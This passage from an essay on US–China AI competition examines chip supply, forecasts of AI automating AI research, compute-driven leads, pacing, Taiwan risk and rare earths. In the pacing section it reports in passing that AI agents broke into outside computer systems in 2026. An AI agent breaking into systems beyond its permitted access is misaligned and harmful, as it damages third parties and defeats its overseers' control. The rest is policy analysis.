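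The solar comparison fits older chips much better, because they need no EUV machines and change slowly. According to CSIS, China's capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the global total. Ordinary DRAM is harder to make, but CXMT has taken 10 percent of that market, using imported tools that Washington never fully restricted. HBM is even harder, and in October 2026 CXMT was still discarding most of the HBM it made.

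## How long would dependence have to last to matter?

A few years of dependence would matter a great deal if AI takes over AI research before 2030, but perhaps not much if it spreads slowly through the economy. Nobody cited here expects Chinese chips to match the best American ones before 2030, but several forecasters now expect AI to replace top AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the dependence theory could hold during the years that decide who leads in AI, and the scale theory could come true too late to change the result.

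### Two sets of dates

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects similar changes of mind, including Dwarkesh Patel's, but adds that many people remain sceptical.

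| What happens | When | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI beats top experts at nearly everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Transformative AI arrives | By 2028 | Anthropic |
| AI becomes superintelligent | By 2030 | Dwarkesh Patel |
| Chinese chip supply exceeds Chinese demand | 2028 | Bernstein |
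| Chinese chip supply meets Chinese demand | 2029 or later | Eric Xu of Huawei |
| Chinese factories use Chinese EUV machines | After 2030 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese chips come close to the best American ones | Late 2030s | Dan Wang |

Bernstein and Xu are discussing when China can supply its own market, which it could do with far less compute than the United States, while Epoch AI and Wang are discussing when it can match foreign technology. Bernstein's date, the earliest for Chinese chips, is a year after the date Lifland and colleagues give for AI researchers. In its older essay, the AI Futures Project named 2027 and 2028 as the crucial years and expected SMIC to still be catching up.

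But if the crucial year is 2027, new restrictions have little time to work either. Developers will train most of that year's models on chips they already have or rent, and many of the chips in China came from abroad. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the compute gap in 2027 depends mainly on how strictly Washington enforces its controls. If enforcement is strict, the growth of Chinese chip production matters more by 2030. So the sooner AI automates research, the more smuggling and rentals matter relative to Chinese chip production.

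### How a temporary lead could last

A lead in technology usually shrinks because followers copy the leader. The argument for a lasting lead is that AI now speeds up AI research, so the company with the best models and the most compute also improves fastest.

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

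The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. If so, rivals could copy some of what is producing the acceleration, which is a reason to doubt that the lead would last.

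Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) A model's abilities depend on training compute as well as on software, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress in turn needs people or AI to do the research, and compute to test their ideas. If the two matter equally,

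speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling the speed takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that it's about 12 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute produces part of the speed-up. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, 10 times the labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 3.5 with no extra compute, and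 by a factor of 5.8 with three times the compute. This correction makes AI look less able to improve itself, but it supports the dependence theory, because a developer without chips would miss much of the acceleration.

Faster progress also makes a lead of a given length matter more. Suppose a Chinese laboratory makes every advance six months after an American one. If progress becomes twice as fast, those six months equal a year of progress at the old pace, and if progress becomes ten times as fast, they equal five years.

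These forecasts are less independent than they look. Cotra's argument starts from METR's assessment, and Lifland and colleagues say the same assessment was the biggest reason they changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November, and they warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on one study of one company, and most of the study's key evidence is secret.

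### What more compute would buy

Several technology leaders, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for "pacing" in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Pacing means running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. In a Forethought article, Parrack says he thinks the United States can do this without losing its lead over China, because its real advantage is being several years ahead in compute, not a few months ahead in models.

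Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold lead in compute over a Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5, as in Cotra's formula. The speed advantage could be larger once AI does most of the research, because compute then supplies the labour too. But many AIs working in parallel can't speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

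At that ratio, an advance that takes the American laboratory 12 months takes the Chinese one about 23. If the Chinese laboratory also starts six months behind, it finishes about 17 months behind, within the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic describes in its favourable scenario for 2028. Anthropic describes the same mechanism, arguing that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that this cycle strengthens as models help to build their successors.

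However, American laboratories already had much more compute in 2026, and the model gap did not clearly widen. Either distillation and published research made up for most of the difference in research speed, or the difference is smaller than Parrack thinks. For the lead to last, copying would have to become harder as well. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese laboratories use American models to do their own AI research, which would speed up their progress too.

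Like Heim, Parrack also expects more compute to mean more AI workers, about nine times as many at the national ratio of 9 to 1. Parrack adds a case in which China puts half of its compute into research and the United States merely matches that amount. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, then

(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

so the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else. This part of the argument doesn't need AI to accelerate its own development. It also survives theft. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the finished model, but it would still have fewer chips to run it on.

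### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack raises three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. Suppose the national ratio is 9 to 1 and the leading American laboratory has 15 percent of American compute. The laboratory would then have 1.35 times as much compute as all of China, so China could not match it even by pooling everything. If China put two-thirds of its compute into one project, the American laboratory would have twice as much as that project, and by Cotra's formula its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.9 times. Distillation could easily offset an advantage that small.

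Pooling would also take chips away from Chinese companies that serve customers, and the project would have to combine Huawei and Nvidia chips, which run different software. The project could run separate experiments on each type, but using both in one training run would be much harder.

A more serious possibility is that the United States slows down and export controls then fail. In Rhodium Group's looser scenario, with fast growth in Chinese chip production, the national gap falls to 3 to 1 by 2030. If the gap between laboratories shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, the American laboratory's research would be only 8 percent faster. The United States would then find it hard to regain any time it had given up for safety.

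Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. It would have to judge how far behind China was, which would be harder if Chinese companies withheld their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest separating the abilities that Chinese developers build with their own compute, talent and data from those they get from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. If American laboratories slowed down, the abilities China gets from the United States would grow more slowly too. A slowdown therefore looks safer under the dependence theory than under the scale theory.

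### If adoption sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but think how fast depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such limits as permanent and want to study how institutions could test drugs faster.

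They also doubt that AI is close to automating its own research. AI has improved quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This fits METR's findings, which mostly concern tasks with clear answers. The disagreement is about how much of AI research consists of such tasks. If people still have to choose what to study, faster coding and testing will help until researchers run short of good ideas to test.

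On this view, a lead of six months matters little. A hospital that needs five years to reorganise its work around AI will hardly notice that its first model was six months behind an American one. Chinese chipmakers would also have time to improve before most of the demand arrived. Slow adoption therefore supports the scale theory, at least in its weak form.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy each advance, just as America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project, and four years would be a long time if AI were improving itself. The article also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, while the broader tests show four to eight.

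Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry's constraints and Beijing's policy have together led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Three of these contests depend on compute to different degrees.

- **Robotics.** According to Anthropic, Beijing's AI+ programme gives priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. A factory robot can run a small model on a modest chip, which SMIC can make without EUV machines. Training good robot models may still take a lot of compute.
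- **Cheap open models.** These can win users abroad without Chinese chips, though not necessarily much revenue.
- **Use in industry.** Slightly older models are often good enough, but running the larger ones takes chips in China.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It considers model quality the most important part of the competition but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Wang also thinks the outcome will depend on more than chips, and argues in his Freedom Frequency essay that Americans must settle their fears about AI if they want to pull ahead. He adds that American laboratories' revenue and compute attract researchers from China, so a country short of chips can also lose talent.

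Fast adoption, though, requires a lot of computing power for inference, which supports the dependence theory. In the RAND commentary, Heim points out that even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training leading models. China's smaller supply would matter more the faster organisations adopted AI, and most if they wanted millions of AI workers at once.

### Taiwan

All of these forecasts assume that TSMC keeps producing chips in Taiwan. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most of that production, and TSMC's advanced chip factories in Arizona are far too small to replace it. The disruption would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, because TSMC makes most of the logic dies for American companies, while SMIC makes most of Huawei's.

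If chip production in Taiwan stopped, the American lead would last for a while, because data centres would still have their existing chips. Suppose it stopped at the start of 2027, when China had 4 million H100-equivalents and the United States had nine times as many, or 36 million. If American companies then got no new chips, while Chinese factories made 3.6 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and doubled their output every year, China would have about 29 million by the end of 2029 and would catch up early in 2030.

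Nearly every assumption here favours China. Doubling every year is the optimistic case for Huawei, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC's American factories would give the United States some new chips. SMIC also relies on Dutch and Japanese machines, which the suppliers would almost certainly stop servicing after a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China would also lose its supply of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes them. Even so, a long interruption is one of the few events that could reverse the compute gap instead of only narrowing it.

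### Rare earths and bargaining

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, lasers, polishing materials and other products. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Chipmaking needs only small amounts, but the metals are hard to replace. Lithography machines use rare-earth magnets to position wafers, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines.

In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products containing even small amounts of its rare earths. Applications for those used in advanced chips would be reviewed individually. Beijing suspended the rule weeks later as part of a truce in which Washington also suspended a broad export rule. This showed that China could get US restrictions loosened without making a better chip.

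Each country therefore depends on the other for something it can't replace quickly. New rare earth refineries take years to build, though probably less time than an EUV industry. Companies can also store a small quantity of rare earths much more easily than China can store the compute it will need in 2030. Beijing's advantage may well run out first, but it would still be useful in 2027, when access to American chips could matter most.

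Rhodium Group thinks the most likely American policy is a muddle between looser and tighter controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement to slow AI if it would leave China permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use a threat to encourage a mutual deal. Beijing could respond to such a threat by withholding rare earths. An agreement might also require the United States to ease its chip controls, which would end dependence through diplomacy while Chinese factories were still behind.

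### A technical change

Dependence could also end if AI stopped needing the parts that China finds hardest to make. DeepSeek has already cut how much data its models must keep in memory, and Huawei's 950PR uses no HBM. If these methods worked for most inference and training, Huawei could use more of the logic dies SMIC can produce. With plentiful memory, Nvidia's 2026 output would have been about 6 times Huawei's instead of 26 times, and a design that needed very little HBM would narrow the gap similarly. American companies would use the design too, but they would gain less because memory limits them less.

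Developing an alternative to dense logic would take longer. Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic dies in its AI chips until 2030, and stacking still uses the DUV machines that Congress may restrict further. Better ways of training over slow connections might help sooner by letting Chinese developers combine ordinary clusters in different cities.

Anthropic expects advanced AI models to shorten semiconductor research and development, which would help whichever country had the best models and the most compute to run them. But Chinese engineers might gain more, even with a model six months older, because they are trying to reproduce machines that already exist, while ASML and TSMC have to invent the next ones. Both groups would still have to build and test the parts and wait months for wafers to pass through a factory.
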